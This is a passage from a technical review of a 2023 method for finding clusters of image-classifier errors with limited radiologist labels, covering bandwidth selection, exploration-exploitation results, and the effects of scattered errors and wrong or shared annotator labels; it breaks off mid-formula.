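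Greedy selection can choose a worse set when an item with a high diagonal entry is similar to several others. Suppose p and q each have a diagonal entry of 0.9 and no similarity to each other, while r has a diagonal entry of 1 and a similarity of 0.6 to both. When selecting two items, the greedy procedure picks r first and ends with a determinant of 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. Picking p and q would have given 0.81.

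Nguyen and Nguyen correct such mistakes with a local search that swaps an item in the batch for one outside it whenever that raises the determinant, and stops when no swap helps. Here, replacing r is enough to reach the best pair. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016) analysed a similar method, a greedy start followed by swaps, in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*. They proved a better guarantee than for the greedy procedure alone when the matrix is well-conditioned, which roughly means that its important directions have comparable strength. In their experiments, the improvement was significant for larger sets.

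The theoretical guarantees are still weak. The guarantee that Nguyen and Nguyen cite for the greedy procedure shrinks in proportion to 1/s!, where s is the batch size. For s = 25, this factor is less than 10⁻²⁵. In practice, greedy selection does well on many tasks, which is the usual argument for it.

Nguyen and Nguyen's method, which they call a sampler, looks for the single most probable batch instead of drawing one at random, so two runs with the same settings should make the same queries. Kulesza and Taskar did the same for their news summaries because the most probable set worked better than a random draw.

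### How far one answer reaches

Labels affect the values of other items only through the similarities, so the bandwidth h matters a great deal. If h is tiny, every item is similar only to itself. The vector k in the prediction then contains only zeros, so each unlabelled item keeps its starting value and the radiologist's answers have no effect on the next batch. If h is huge, one error raises the values of the whole pool.

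The user can't tune h on known failure patterns, because there are none at the start. Nguyen and Nguyen calculate it from the features and predicted labels alone. They require the similarity matrix to differ from the identity matrix, which is what it would be if no two items were similar, by at least a set amount δ. From this they derive a condition on the two bandwidths:

D_X/h_X² + D_Y/h_Y² ≤ ln((N − 1)/δ²)

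D_X is the average squared distance between the features of two items, D_Y is the average squared distance between their predicted labels, and h_X and h_Y are the corresponding bandwidths. The paper recommends making the two terms equal, with their sum at the limit.

Nguyen and Nguyen's default for δ, about 0.0000014, makes the requirement very weak. In a pool of 6,000 items, one pair out of 18 million with a similarity of 0.0001 would satisfy it. The bandwidth that the formula produces matters more in practice. For 6,000 items, the limit is 35.6, so each term is 17.8. Nguyen and Nguyen rescale each of the 512 features to the same spread, which makes the typical distance between two images 32. The bandwidth for features is then about 7.6. Similarity falls to 0.5 at a distance of 8.9, to 0.1 at 16.3, and to about 0.0001 at the typical distance.

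One answer therefore affects only images that are much closer than usual to the queried one. Whether such images exist depends on the embedding. If the 512 features were independent and normally distributed, practically no two images would be closer than 25, and the queries would give the search almost no information about other images. Features taken from a trained classifier are far from independent, so real images can lie much closer together. But the formula uses only average distances, so it doesn't show whether an error's nearest neighbours are close enough to be affected. A user could check this before paying for any labels by measuring how similar each item is to its k nearest neighbours.

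With the same default and only two categories, the factor for predicted labels is less than 0.00000002 for any two items with different predictions, whatever their features. Finding a missed collapsed lung therefore does not help the algorithm judge a nearly identical X-ray on which the classifier did report a collapse. This is partly reasonable, because if two almost identical X-rays receive opposite predictions, an error on one suggests that the other prediction is correct. But the links that define a pattern ignore predicted labels, so a single pattern can contain both missed collapses and false alarms. The missed collapses found so far would not help the search find the false alarms in the same pattern.

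## What the 2023 experiments show about exploration and exploitation

Nguyen and Nguyen's algorithm balances exploration and exploitation through the weight ϑ, which the user sets before the search. They ran it with five values of ϑ on 15 pools of images. Pure exploitation (ϑ = 0) found the most patterns on average at both budgets, but its lead almost disappeared at the larger one. In the one pool whose full search they describe, the settings that mixed exploration and exploitation overtook pure exploitation.

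### Fifteen pools with known patterns

The pools come from Domino, a 2022 benchmark for methods that look for error slices in labelled data. Each pool has about 6,000 images. For every image, the benchmark supplies the true label, the classifier's embedding and the classifier's probability for each category. Nguyen and Nguyen hid the true labels and revealed them only in response to queries, so the simulated annotator never made a mistake.

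The 2023 experiments first used the true labels to identify the failure patterns in each pool, with M = 10 and k between 7 and 24. The pools are numbered as datasets 1 to 15, starting with the one where scattered errors dominate most. The published scores and plots imply 67 patterns in total, with two to eight in each pool.

The experiments used the same embedding to define the patterns and to measure similarity during the search. They therefore test how quickly a search finds groups of errors that lie close together in that embedding. They can't show whether errors with a shared cause lie close together in it.

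The experiments compared five values of ϑ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with uniform random sampling, averaged over 30 runs, and with two active-learning methods, BADGE and Coreset. Each method queried 25 images per round. BADGE favours images that the classifier is uncertain about and that would change it in different ways. Coreset spreads the labels so that no image is far from a labelled one. Both normally retrain the classifier after each batch, but Nguyen and Nguyen skipped this step because the search needs a fixed classifier.

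### The overall results

The table gives averages over the 15 pools. A low number is better in the second column and a high number in the last two.

| Method | Share of pool queried before the first pattern | Patterns found with 10% of the pool | Patterns found with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ϑ = 0 | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| ϑ = 0.25 | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 17% | 14% | 24% |
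| ϑ = 1 | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| Uniform sampling | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| BADGE | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| Coreset | 44% | 0% | 2% |

The largest difference is between the first four rows and the rest. The advantage of pure exploitation over uniform sampling is unlikely to be luck, because with 20% of the pool labelled, it was at least 13 percentage points in 13 of the 15 pools, and the methods were practically level in the other two.

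The four methods in the lower half all ignore whether the classifier was right. Uniform sampling does so by design, and at ϑ = 1 the algorithm considers only where the labelled images lie. Without retraining, Coreset also considers only their location, and BADGE keeps using the classifier's original predictions. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that a search should learn from the annotator's answers. They give much less evidence about whether it needs a Gaussian process and a determinant to do so, because they included no simpler method that learns from the answers.

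Nguyen and Nguyen suspect that the active-learning methods did badly because they are designed to refine the boundary between categories, not to isolate clusters of errors. The methods' poor results could also come from the missing retraining step or from how they spread their queries. Active learning can work well on the related task of learning which errors belong to a given slice, for which Zhang and colleagues found uncertainty-based methods the most effective.

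The paper's text reports better results for the algorithm than its figures show. According to the text, all five settings significantly outperform uniform sampling at the 20% budget and find more than a third of the patterns. In the figures, the algorithm found 7% of the patterns at ϑ = 1, against 6% for uniform sampling, and even the best setting averaged slightly under a third.

### A fast start that slows down

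Pure exploitation and ϑ = 0.25 tie at 11% in the second column, but they behave very differently. In the median pool, pure exploitation confirmed its first pattern after querying 3% of the images (about 180), compared with 10% (about 600) for ϑ = 0.25. But on dataset 1, where about seven in eight errors are scattered, pure exploitation had to query 76% of the pool, compared with 55% for uniform sampling and 23% for ϑ = 0.25. That pool alone accounts for about half of pure exploitation's average.

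Counting patterns instead of averaging percentages shows what happened after the fast start.

| ϑ | Patterns found in the first 10% of the pool | Further patterns found in the next 10% | Total out of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Pure exploitation gained its whole lead in the first 10%. After that, ϑ = 0.25 and ϑ = 0.5 found slightly more new patterns. When the budget doubled from about 600 labels to 1,200, pure exploitation found six more patterns, all in datasets 3 to 6, and none in the other 11 pools.

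None of the settings found many patterns. With 600 labels, pure exploitation confirmed an average of one pattern per pool. A hospital with that budget might learn of one way its classifier fails, while three or four others would probably remain hidden.

### The reversal on dataset 10

Nguyen and Nguyen plot the progress of each search on dataset 10, which has 6,107 images, 1,304 errors and four patterns.

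| | ϑ = 0 | ϑ = 0.25 | ϑ = 0.5 | ϑ = 0.75 | ϑ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool queried before the first pattern | 2% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Patterns found with 10% of the pool | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patterns found with 20% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With a budget of 3% of the pool, only pure exploitation would have found anything. By 10%, two of the mixed settings had overtaken it. All three had found every pattern after about 100 rounds, or roughly 40% of the pool.

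According to Nguyen and Nguyen, pure exploitation's share of patterns found stayed below its share of images queried throughout the search. That can't be true of the early rounds, because it had found one of the four patterns (25%) after querying 2% of the pool. If the claim holds after 40% of the pool had been queried, pure exploitation had still found only one pattern, because two would have been 50%.

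The remaining budget plausibly explains this. An error in an unexplored region leads to a confirmed pattern only if enough queries remain to find nine more errors linked to it. Exploration therefore takes time to produce patterns, while exploitation can quickly complete the pattern nearest to the known errors but may then have no good lead to another. A short search ends before exploration has found enough patterns to make up for the queries it used. ENS takes the number of remaining queries into account, which a fixed ϑ can't do.

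This doesn't fully explain why pure exploitation stalled for so long. The reset should have sent the search elsewhere after the first pattern, and pure exploitation did keep finding errors on dataset 10, but they didn't form a second pattern. About 550 of the pool's errors are scattered, so the search may have followed many of those. It may also have used queries rediscovering the first pattern. The four patterns average about 190 members each, and errors in a distant part of the confirmed pattern look like a new group until the search finds the errors that connect them to the rest. A record of which errors each batch found would show which explanation is right.

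Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the result to the missing exploration term. The comparison with the mixed settings supports this explanation but covers only one pool. The paper gives no averages for budgets above 20%, so readers can't tell how often such a reversal happens.

### How much the ranking of the settings can bear

Each pool has so few patterns that finding one more can change its score considerably. Dataset 15 has two patterns, so finding one more raises its score by 50 percentage points and the overall average by more than three. At the 20% budget, ϑ = 0 and ϑ = 0.5 differ by less than two points, which is as much as one pattern in a pool of four adds to the overall average. Without dataset 6, ϑ = 0.5 would have come first, with 33% against 30%.

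Comparing the results pool by pool leads to the same conclusion. At the 20% budget, pure exploitation found more patterns than ϑ = 0.5 in four pools, fewer in three and equally many in eight. In five pools, all four settings from 0 to 0.75 had identical scores, so those pools don't help rank them. The evidence for pure exploitation is stronger at the 10% budget, where it found more patterns than ϑ = 0.5 in six pools, fewer in one and equally many in eight. Its average lead there is about 7 points with a standard error of 4, which suggests an advantage but could still be due to chance.

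The paper reports a spread across pools of 18 percentage points for the 33% that pure exploitation achieved, and of 24 points for the 31% at ϑ = 0.5. Within each pool, the reported variation is zero because the algorithm makes no random choices. The result is still uncertain, because every image has the same value of interest before the radiologist has labelled anything. At ϑ = 0, every possible first batch is therefore equally good, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Shuffling the images could change which ones the search finds. Repeating each search from many different first batches would show how much of pure exploitation's fast start, or of its failure on dataset 1, was due to luck.

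The scoring rule also favours exploitation. A search that finds nine linked errors in each of four patterns scores zero, while one that finds ten in a single pattern scores 25%. This is a reasonable rule for a user who wants firm evidence, but it makes a search that spreads its queries look as though it had learned nothing. *ProbeLLM* suggests a more gradual measure for searches that test language models:

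U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

Here K is the number of failure modes discovered, n_k is the number of errors found in mode k, and m is the maximum number of errors credited per mode. With m = 10, the search that found nine errors in each of four patterns would score 36, and the other search would score 10. The two rules can therefore rank the same searches in opposite orders. Reporting both scores would show whether the settings with more exploration were close to confirming patterns or had hardly found any.

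"Pure exploitation" is a somewhat misleading name for ϑ = 0, because the high starting value of unexplored images and the reset both make the search explore, even with no weight on diversity. The good results at ϑ = 0 therefore don't imply that a greedy search without these two features, such as one that always queries the partition with the highest error rate so far, would do as well.

### The missing competitors

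A fairer test would include other methods that learn from the annotator. The 2023 comparison omits the two obvious candidates, the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues and Bansal and Weld's coverage search. The pools have the features and confidence scores that both methods use. Both normally search only confident predictions of one category, so the test would require extending them to the whole pool or restricting all the methods to the same part of it.

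The test should also include simple rules. One would query at random until it found an error, then query that error's nearest neighbours, and return to random queries once several neighbours in a row were correct. If it did about as well as ϑ = 0, a more complex method would be hard to justify. Another is the least-confident search, already a strong baseline for finding single errors. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 13 ways of selecting items on 17 models that classify computer code. Uncertainty measures were again effective at finding errors early, although only some of the findings from image classifiers carried over and the results varied a lot between tasks. The study counted single errors, so it does not show whether such a search would find ten linked ones.

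The choice of measure would affect this wider comparison too. Coverage search, which favours varied errors, would probably do badly under a rule that requires ten linked errors. The bandit, which has no reset, might do well in a pool with one large pattern and poorly in a pool with several. Reporting results at several budgets and under both scoring rules would at least show such effects. Nguyen and Nguyen have published their code, and the comparison would need no annotators because the true labels already exist.

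### Changing the balance during the search

Later work has adjusted the balance between exploration and exploitation in several ways, but none of it reruns the 2023 comparison with a ϑ that changes over time. The closest in method is *Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning* (2026), which selects animal-sound recordings for people to label. Before each batch, it assembles a set of mostly high-scoring candidates, adds some random ones, and uses a determinant to pick a varied batch. The random share is 40% while there are fewer than 100 labels, 25% from 100 to 299, and 15% from 300 onwards, because the scores become more reliable as labels accumulate. But the purpose is to train a classifier, and the schedule depends on the number of labels used, not the number remaining.

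Engineers face a similar choice when they use a limited number of simulations to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) found that strategies that balanced exploration and exploitation evenly sometimes did worse than ones that shifted towards exploitation. Exploration helped most at the start, when the search had to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and exploitation helped later to refine the estimate of that boundary.

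The 2023 results don't fit this order neatly, because pure exploitation was strongest at the beginning and the mixed settings caught up later. One reason may be that confirming a first pattern requires only one good lead, whereas an engineer needs to locate the whole boundary. For failure patterns, it might be better to exploit until the first pattern is confirmed, then explore, and return to exploitation when too few queries remain to follow up a new lead. This schedule is a guess based on the averages, but it would be easy to test on the 15 pools.

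*AutoODD* (2025) varies the balance between exploration and exploitation in a search where a language model proposes test inputs and a Gaussian process overrides its choice a set share of the time. Raising that share helped the search exploit known patterns but made it more likely to miss separate groups of failures. With no overrides, the search found far fewer failures.

*ProbeLLM* adjusts the balance between exploration and exploitation during the search. It generates test questions instead of choosing them from a fixed pool, and each new question either explores a new topic or varies an earlier one. An upper-confidence-bound rule, like the bandit's, selects between these options based on how often each has led to errors. Across 12 language models and five benchmarks, the share of exploratory questions ranged from 27% to 82% and had no fixed relation to the error rate. This makes it doubtful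 that one value of ϑ would suit every classifier, but it would take a direct comparison on the same models to establish that an adaptive rule beats a well-chosen fixed one.

A weight may not be necessary. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures of robots and self-driving systems. It starts from a sum of predicted failure and diversity, much like Nguyen and Nguyen's matrix, but in practice applies the two criteria one after the other. The search first selects the test scenarios that would add most to the coverage so far, then keeps those whose predicted severity exceeds a threshold, and finally picks a varied batch from them. The balance still depends on settings, because the user must choose the threshold and the number of scenarios that pass the first step. However, a severity threshold is easier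 to interpret than a ϑ of 0.5.

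## How scattered errors and wrong labels make the search harder

Papers on this subject use "noise" to mean either scattered errors, which are real mistakes by the classifier that belong to no pattern, or wrong labels, which are mistakes by the annotator. Nguyen and Nguyen's pools contained many scattered errors, but their simulated annotator was always right, so their results concern only scattered errors.

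### Dead ends

Nguyen and Nguyen describe how common scattered errors are with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = errors inside failure patterns / scattered errors

If a search came across errors in random order, it would find 1/SNR scattered errors on average before its first error from a pattern. SNR ranges from 0.15 to 3.78 across the 15 pools. At the lowest value, the search would find between six and seven scattered errors first, on average, while at the highest, the first error would belong to a pattern nearly four times out of five.

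An exploiting search labels several neighbours of each scattered error before it moves elsewhere, and it can continue longer if some of those neighbours are scattered errors too. In dataset 3, about 15% of the images are scattered errors. If they were spread evenly, five queries around any one of them would reveal at least one more error 56% of the time.

A group of nine linked errors also counts as scattered, however similar the errors are. Following up such a group wastes more of the annotation budget than following up an isolated error.

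### Results by signal-to-noise ratio

Nguyen and Nguyen divide their pools by SNR into three classes of five. The SNR is at most 0.47 in the low class, 0.69 to 1.39 in the medium class and at least 1.75 in the high class.

| Method | Share of pool queried before the first pattern (low / medium / high SNR) | Patterns found with 20% of the pool (low / medium / high SNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 48% / 29% / 22% | 0% / 2% / 16% |
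| ϑ = 0 | 22% / 4% / 3% | 29% / 31% / 38% |
| ϑ = 0.25 | 16% / 9% / 8% | 10% / 26% / 50% |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 27% / 15% / 7% | 14% / 27% / 52% |
| ϑ = 0.75 | 27% / 17% / 8% | 5% / 24% / 43% |
| ϑ = 1 | 50% / 35% / 22% | 0% / 5% / 15% |

The paper's tables are easy to misread because they list these classes under the heading "Noise Magnitude". "Low" there means low SNR, which is the hardest case, not the least noisy one.

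Every method found its first pattern sooner at high SNR. Nguyen and Nguyen explain the low-SNR results by saying that pure exploitation can get trapped among scattered errors, while ϑ = 0.25 moves on. But the evidence for this comes from one pool (dataset 1), where pure exploitation was exceptionally slow. In the other four low-SNR pools, pure exploitation needed an average of 9% of the images to find a pattern, compared with 14% for ϑ = 0.25.

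The results at the 20% budget also don't fit the explanation. Pure exploitation found the most patterns in the low-SNR class, 7 out of 26, compared with 3 for ϑ = 0.5. In the high-SNR class, it found 6 out of 16, while ϑ = 0.5 found 8. If scattered errors were the main danger for an exploiting search, it should have done relatively worse at low SNR. The counts are too small to establish the opposite, but they don't support the advice that a user who expects many scattered errors should explore more.

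### Why the classes are not a controlled test

The comparison does not isolate the effect of scattered errors, because the three classes also contain different images and classifiers and differ in k, the number of nearest neighbours. k is 7 or 8 in the low class, 10 to 16 in the medium class and 15 to 24 in the high class. A larger k tends to both raise the ratio and enlarge the patterns.

The published counts imply that the average pattern has about 50 members in the low-SNR pools, 125 in the medium-SNR pools and 270 in the high-SNR pools. The average number of scattered errors per pool falls only from about 745 in the low-SNR pools to 390 in the high-SNR pools. The high-SNR pools are therefore easier partly because their patterns are more than five times as large as those in the low-SNR pools.

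Uniform sampling needed 48% of a pool at low SNR but only 22% at high SNR. It ignores the annotator's answers, so scattered errors can't affect which examples it picks, and a drop in misleading errors can't explain the improvement. The size of the patterns probably does.

Pools with similar SNRs can also give very different results. Datasets 4 and 5 both have an SNR of 0.47, but with 20% of the pool labelled, pure exploitation found two of three patterns in one and two of eight in the other. Datasets 9 and 10 have SNRs of 1.38 and 1.39, but the search with ϑ = 0.5 found one of five patterns in dataset 9 and three of four in dataset 10.

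A cleaner experiment would use one pool, keep k fixed, and treat a random half of the scattered errors as correct predictions. The patterns would stay the same, because a scattered error has no link to any member of a pattern. Repeating the search with different shares of the scattered errors treated this way would show how much they alone hinder the search.

### One wrong label in twenty

Wrong labels create errors that don't exist. Take a classifier with two possible answers that is wrong on 5% of X-rays, and a radiologist who gives the wrong label 5% of the time, independently of everything else. The search sees an apparent error whenever the label and the prediction differ, which happens in two ways:

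- The classifier is wrong and the radiologist is right: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.
- The classifier is right and the radiologist is wrong: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%.

Half of all apparent errors are therefore false. One real error in twenty stays hidden because the label is also wrong and matches the model's answer.

The damage from wrong labels depends on how often the classifier errs in the part of the pool being searched. If 5% of labels are wrong and the classifier errs on 60% of the examples in a region, real errors make up 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the answers and false ones make up 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, so about 97% of the apparent errors are real.

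One remedy is to collect three independent labels for every X-ray and use the majority label. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three labels are wrong. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

| Classifier's error rate in the region | Apparent errors that are real, one label | Apparent errors that are real, majority of three |
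|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 58% |
| 5% | 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 97% | 99.5% |

Independent wrong labels do the most harm during exploration, when the search is looking for a first lead in regions where errors are rare. They matter much less once the search is confirming a dense pattern. They act like additional scattered errors. In dataset 1, labelling the whole pool with wrong labels at this rate would produce about 276 false errors and lower the apparent SNR from 0.15 to below 0.1.

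With three labels per item, a budget of 600 labels would cover only 200 X-rays. Far fewer labels are needed if a second is requested only when the first contradicts the classifier, and a third only when the first two disagree. In the example, this adds 14% to the number of labels, and 91% of the errors that remain after the check are real. However, it doesn't catch errors hidden by a first label that wrongly agrees with the classifier. About 5% of the real errors would remain unseen, compared with under 1% if every X-ray had three labels.

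### Mistakes that annotators share

Independent wrong labels rarely form a pattern by themselves. With a 5% rate and k = 7, a false error has an average of 0.35 others among its seven nearest neighbours, so a chain of ten is very unlikely. (With k = 24 the average is 1.2, and chance groups become a more serious possibility.)

However, real annotators often make mistakes for a reason. Suppose that in 240 of the 6,000 X-rays a fold of skin looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. Each radiologist misreads 70% of these X-rays and 2% of the others. Overall, each radiologist is wrong 4.7% of the time, almost the same rate as before. But if the classifier reads the skin folds correctly, the search will find up to 168 false errors that resemble one another and confirm them as a failure pattern.

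A majority vote among three radiologists gets 78% of these X-rays wrong, more than a single radiologist does. Across all the X-rays, the vote lowers the rate of wrong labels only to 3.2%, compared with 0.7% if the mistakes were independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for voters whose mistakes are independent apart from a shared cause. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which that cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is 4%, so a vote among a hundred radiologists would be slightly worse than a vote among three.

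Shared mistakes can also hide a real pattern. If the radiologists and the classifier both overlook small lung collapses on X-rays without a drain, the search counts the classifier's misses as correct predictions.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a program that decides after each judgement whether to accept a label or pay for another check. In their model, an annotator's answer depends partly on the truth and partly on a bias that stays the same while the program works on an item. If the bias influences the answers more than the truth does, a program that treats them as independent assigns increasing confidence to a wrong label.

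A program that allows for bias avoids this false certainty, but more checks may still not reveal whether the label is right. At a certain strength of bias, checks on a wrong label that the bias favours produce the same answers as checks on a correct label without bias. Suppose a program starts with a 70% probability that the label is right and a 30% probability that the bias is present. Even if the label is wrong, repeated checks will eventually bring the first probability to about 84%, where it stays. Yang and colleagues prove that requesting a fresh label can distinguish these two cases if the bias affects that request differently. For the hospital, this suggests using different evidence, such as a CT scan, instead of showing the same X-ray to a fourth radiologist.

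Sometimes annotators make the same mistake because the source material is unclear. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a historical document in which the accent in the surname Douvillé had shrunk to a faint dot. Several AI models left out the accent, and a human reviewer who looked only where the models disagreed had no reason to check it.

AI models are cheap additional annotators, but their mistakes can be highly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model that was.

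Some tasks may have no clear truth to recover. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined models that detect sexism in Arabic comments, using comments labelled by three people each. All the models' errors were concentrated on comments that the annotators disagreed about. For these comments, the majority label is only the one that two of the three people chose. A search that relied on it could report a pattern of model failures where the main finding should be that people disagree. Keeping the individual votes alongside the majority label would let the user see the disagreement.

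### How a wrong label spreads

The formulas in the 2023 algorithm treat every answer as exact. If the annotator wrongly reports an error, the Gaussian process raises the estimates for all similar items, as it would for a real error. Later answers nearby can correct the estimates for items farther from the mistake, but they have little effect on those closest to it, because the model treats the wrong answer as certain.

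The standard remedy is a noise variance σ², which tells the model how far a recorded answer may lie from the truth. The prediction for an unlabelled item becomes

mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ g

variance = 1 − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where I is the identity matrix and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. With σ² = 0, these are the original formulas. The table compares them with σ² = 1, again recording 3 for an error and −3 for a correct prediction. In the second row, the labelled X-rays all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another.

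| Unlabelled X-ray | Value of interest, exact answers | Value of interest, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.8 to one apparent error | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of 0.99 to an apparent error and 0.8 to two correct predictions | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of 0.85 to an apparent error and 0.80 to a correct prediction that is almost identical to it | above 0.999 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the two correct predictions have no effect on the exact model's estimate, while in the model with noise they cancel the suspicious answer. The problem is worse in the third row, where two almost identical X-rays have opposite answers. The exact model fits a very steep slope between them, and extending that slope to the unlabelled X-ray gives a mean of 15, five times the number recorded for a real error. A single wrong label next to a near-duplicate can therefore direct the search with great confidence.

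A noise term makes the search slower to respond to real errors as well as wrong labels. It is only an approximation, because it assumes that answers deviate from the truth by varying amounts, whereas a label is either right or wrong. It also assumes that the deviations are independent. If every X-ray with a skin fold has the same wrong label, the answers agree with one another and the model will treat them as correct.

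The noise term would also allow repeated labels. Without it, a second label for the same X-ray gives K two identical rows, so K has no inverse. The algorithm would first need to combine the labels another way, such as by majority vote.

The search's test for patterns would still need to change, because it counts each apparent error as a full member. The test could instead add up the probabilities that the linked errors are real and require the total to reach ten.

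### Experiments with unreliable annotators

Nobody appears to have tested a search for failure patterns when some labels are wrong. The closest experiments are on active learning and measure the trained model's accuracy, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a search would find ten linked errors.

One concern in that field is that an algorithm may select the items that people label badly. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) warns that items a model is uncertain about are also more prone to wrong labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested how much this matters by comparing uncertainty-based selection with random selection on data about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. The simulated annotator made mistakes at random in one condition and more often on difficult items in the other, with the same average error rate across the pool in both.

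On the tumour data, labelling mistakes on difficult items reduced the advantage of uncertainty-based selection more than random mistakes did at six of the eight error rates tested. On the other two datasets, the effects of the two kinds of mistake did not differ reliably at any of the error rates. Even with 30% of labels wrong, uncertainty-based selection did at least as well as random selection on average.

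Uy also tested whether wrong labels do more harm when they fall on difficult items, by comparing them with random mistakes that affected about the same share of the selected items. He found no reliable evidence of extra harm, and on the telescope data the random mistakes were worse in two comparisons. The location of mistakes probably matters more for a pattern search, because its result depends on which errors lie close together, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with patterns found as the measure.

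Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, studied methods that pick one item to represent each neighbourhood of the pool. A wrong label then misrepresents the whole neighbourhood, and the method doesn't return there because it considers the area covered. Their remedy has two steps:

1. A filter looks for labels that are probably wrong. In one version, it trains several simple models on different parts of the labelled data and flags a label if fewer than half of them agree with it.
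2. The search treats the neighbourhood of a flagged item as if nobody had labelled anything there, and picks another item from it.

This improved accuracy on two image datasets with simulated mistakes. The improvement remained when the researchers replaced the filter with a perfect one, so returning to poorly represented areas helped on its own. They also point out that wrong labels tend to cluster because difficult items lie near one another. A version that returned to such areas less often did slightly better on images with real human labels, about 40% of which were wrong.

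Their filter could harm a search for failure patterns. It flags labels that don't fit an item's position in the embedding, but the correct labels of items the classifier gets wrong often don't fit either. For example, an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung may lie among those of healthy lungs because the embedding gives too much weight to the missing drain. The radiologist's correct label would then look like a probable mistake, and the filter would discard the first sign of the pattern.

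### Asking again or asking about a neighbour

After finding an apparent error, the search can use the next query to get a second label for the same item or to label a similar item. Active-learning studies disagree about which is better, and their conclusions depend largely on how often annotators are wrong.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found it better to label many items once than few items repeatedly, provided the workers' quality is above a threshold. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel of annotators will judge an item, likewise found that spreading a budget over more items gave better results. This held at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. Relabelling becomes more useful when annotators are less reliable. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes it as vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong, although this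 figure comes from variants of a single dataset.

The choice of items to relabel also matters. In *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) simulated annotators who made mistakes on 20% of the objects in images. Reviewing a label used as much of the budget as creating one. Spending 10 to 20% of the budget on reviewing the most suspicious labels improved the trained model, but the benefit disappeared at about 30%. Reviewing labels at random produced a worse model than reviewing none.

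*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) uses part of the annotation budget to send suspicious items back to the same annotator. With 30% wrong labels, this produced better models than using the whole budget on new items, while at 10% there was little difference between the relabelling methods. In a harder test with handwritten digits, the simulated annotator confused particular pairs, such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, the model was 85% accurate, compared with 70% without relabelling. But Forhad and Shi assume that each new answer has an independent chance of being right, whereas a radiologist who doesn't recognise skin folds would probably give the same answer again.

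Shafir and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for choosing a similar item instead. The other is that a large pool usually contains good alternatives. They acknowledge that the first reason is weaker when several annotators are available or when an annotator is likely to change their mind.

A second label on the same item shows whether the error is real, while labelling a neighbour helps to show whether the error belongs to a pattern. In the earlier example with 5% model errors and 5% wrong labels, half of the apparent errors are real. If the SNR is 1, half of those belong to a pattern, so the first apparent error has a 25% chance of belonging to one. The table shows how one more label changes that chance if the classifier is wrong on 60% of the items around a pattern member and 5% elsewhere.

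| Next query | Chance of a pattern if the answer is another apparent error | Chance of a pattern if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second label for the same X-ray | 48% | 2.5% |
| First label for a neighbour | 67% | 13% |

The second label is better at ruling out a false lead, but it can never raise the chance of a pattern above 50%, because the error may be real and scattered. The neighbour's label gives stronger support for a pattern and may count towards the ten errors needed to confirm it. Here the second label reduces uncertainty slightly more on average, but if only 1% of labels are wrong, the neighbour's label reduces it more than twice as much. A search with careful annotators should therefore usually move on to a neighbour, while one with careless annotators should first recheck an isolated error.

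Neither option reveals a mistake the annotators share, because they would misread the neighbour too. The best time to look for such a mistake is just after the search confirms a pattern. Checking three of the pattern's ten members against a different source, such as a later CT scan, would add little work to a budget of 600 labels. The 2023 algorithm would need a separate step for this check, because its reset steers later queries away from every confirmed pattern, including the false ones.

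## Searching by slice membership when the labels are known, 2022 to 2025

If the hospital also has an archive of old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, a program can apply Nguyen and Nguyen's definition of a failure pattern to all the classifier's errors without asking the radiologist anything. But the definition relies on distance in an embedding, and a radiologist may see nothing in common among X-rays that are close together in it.

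### Grouping errors without an annotator

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use an embedding that holds both images and text, so that a photograph of a snowy street lies near the words "snowy street". Their method assumes that the items come from a fixed number of groups. Each group j has its own centre and spread in the embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. An item x with true label y and prediction ŷ has the likelihood

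sum over groups j of P(j) × P(position of x | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

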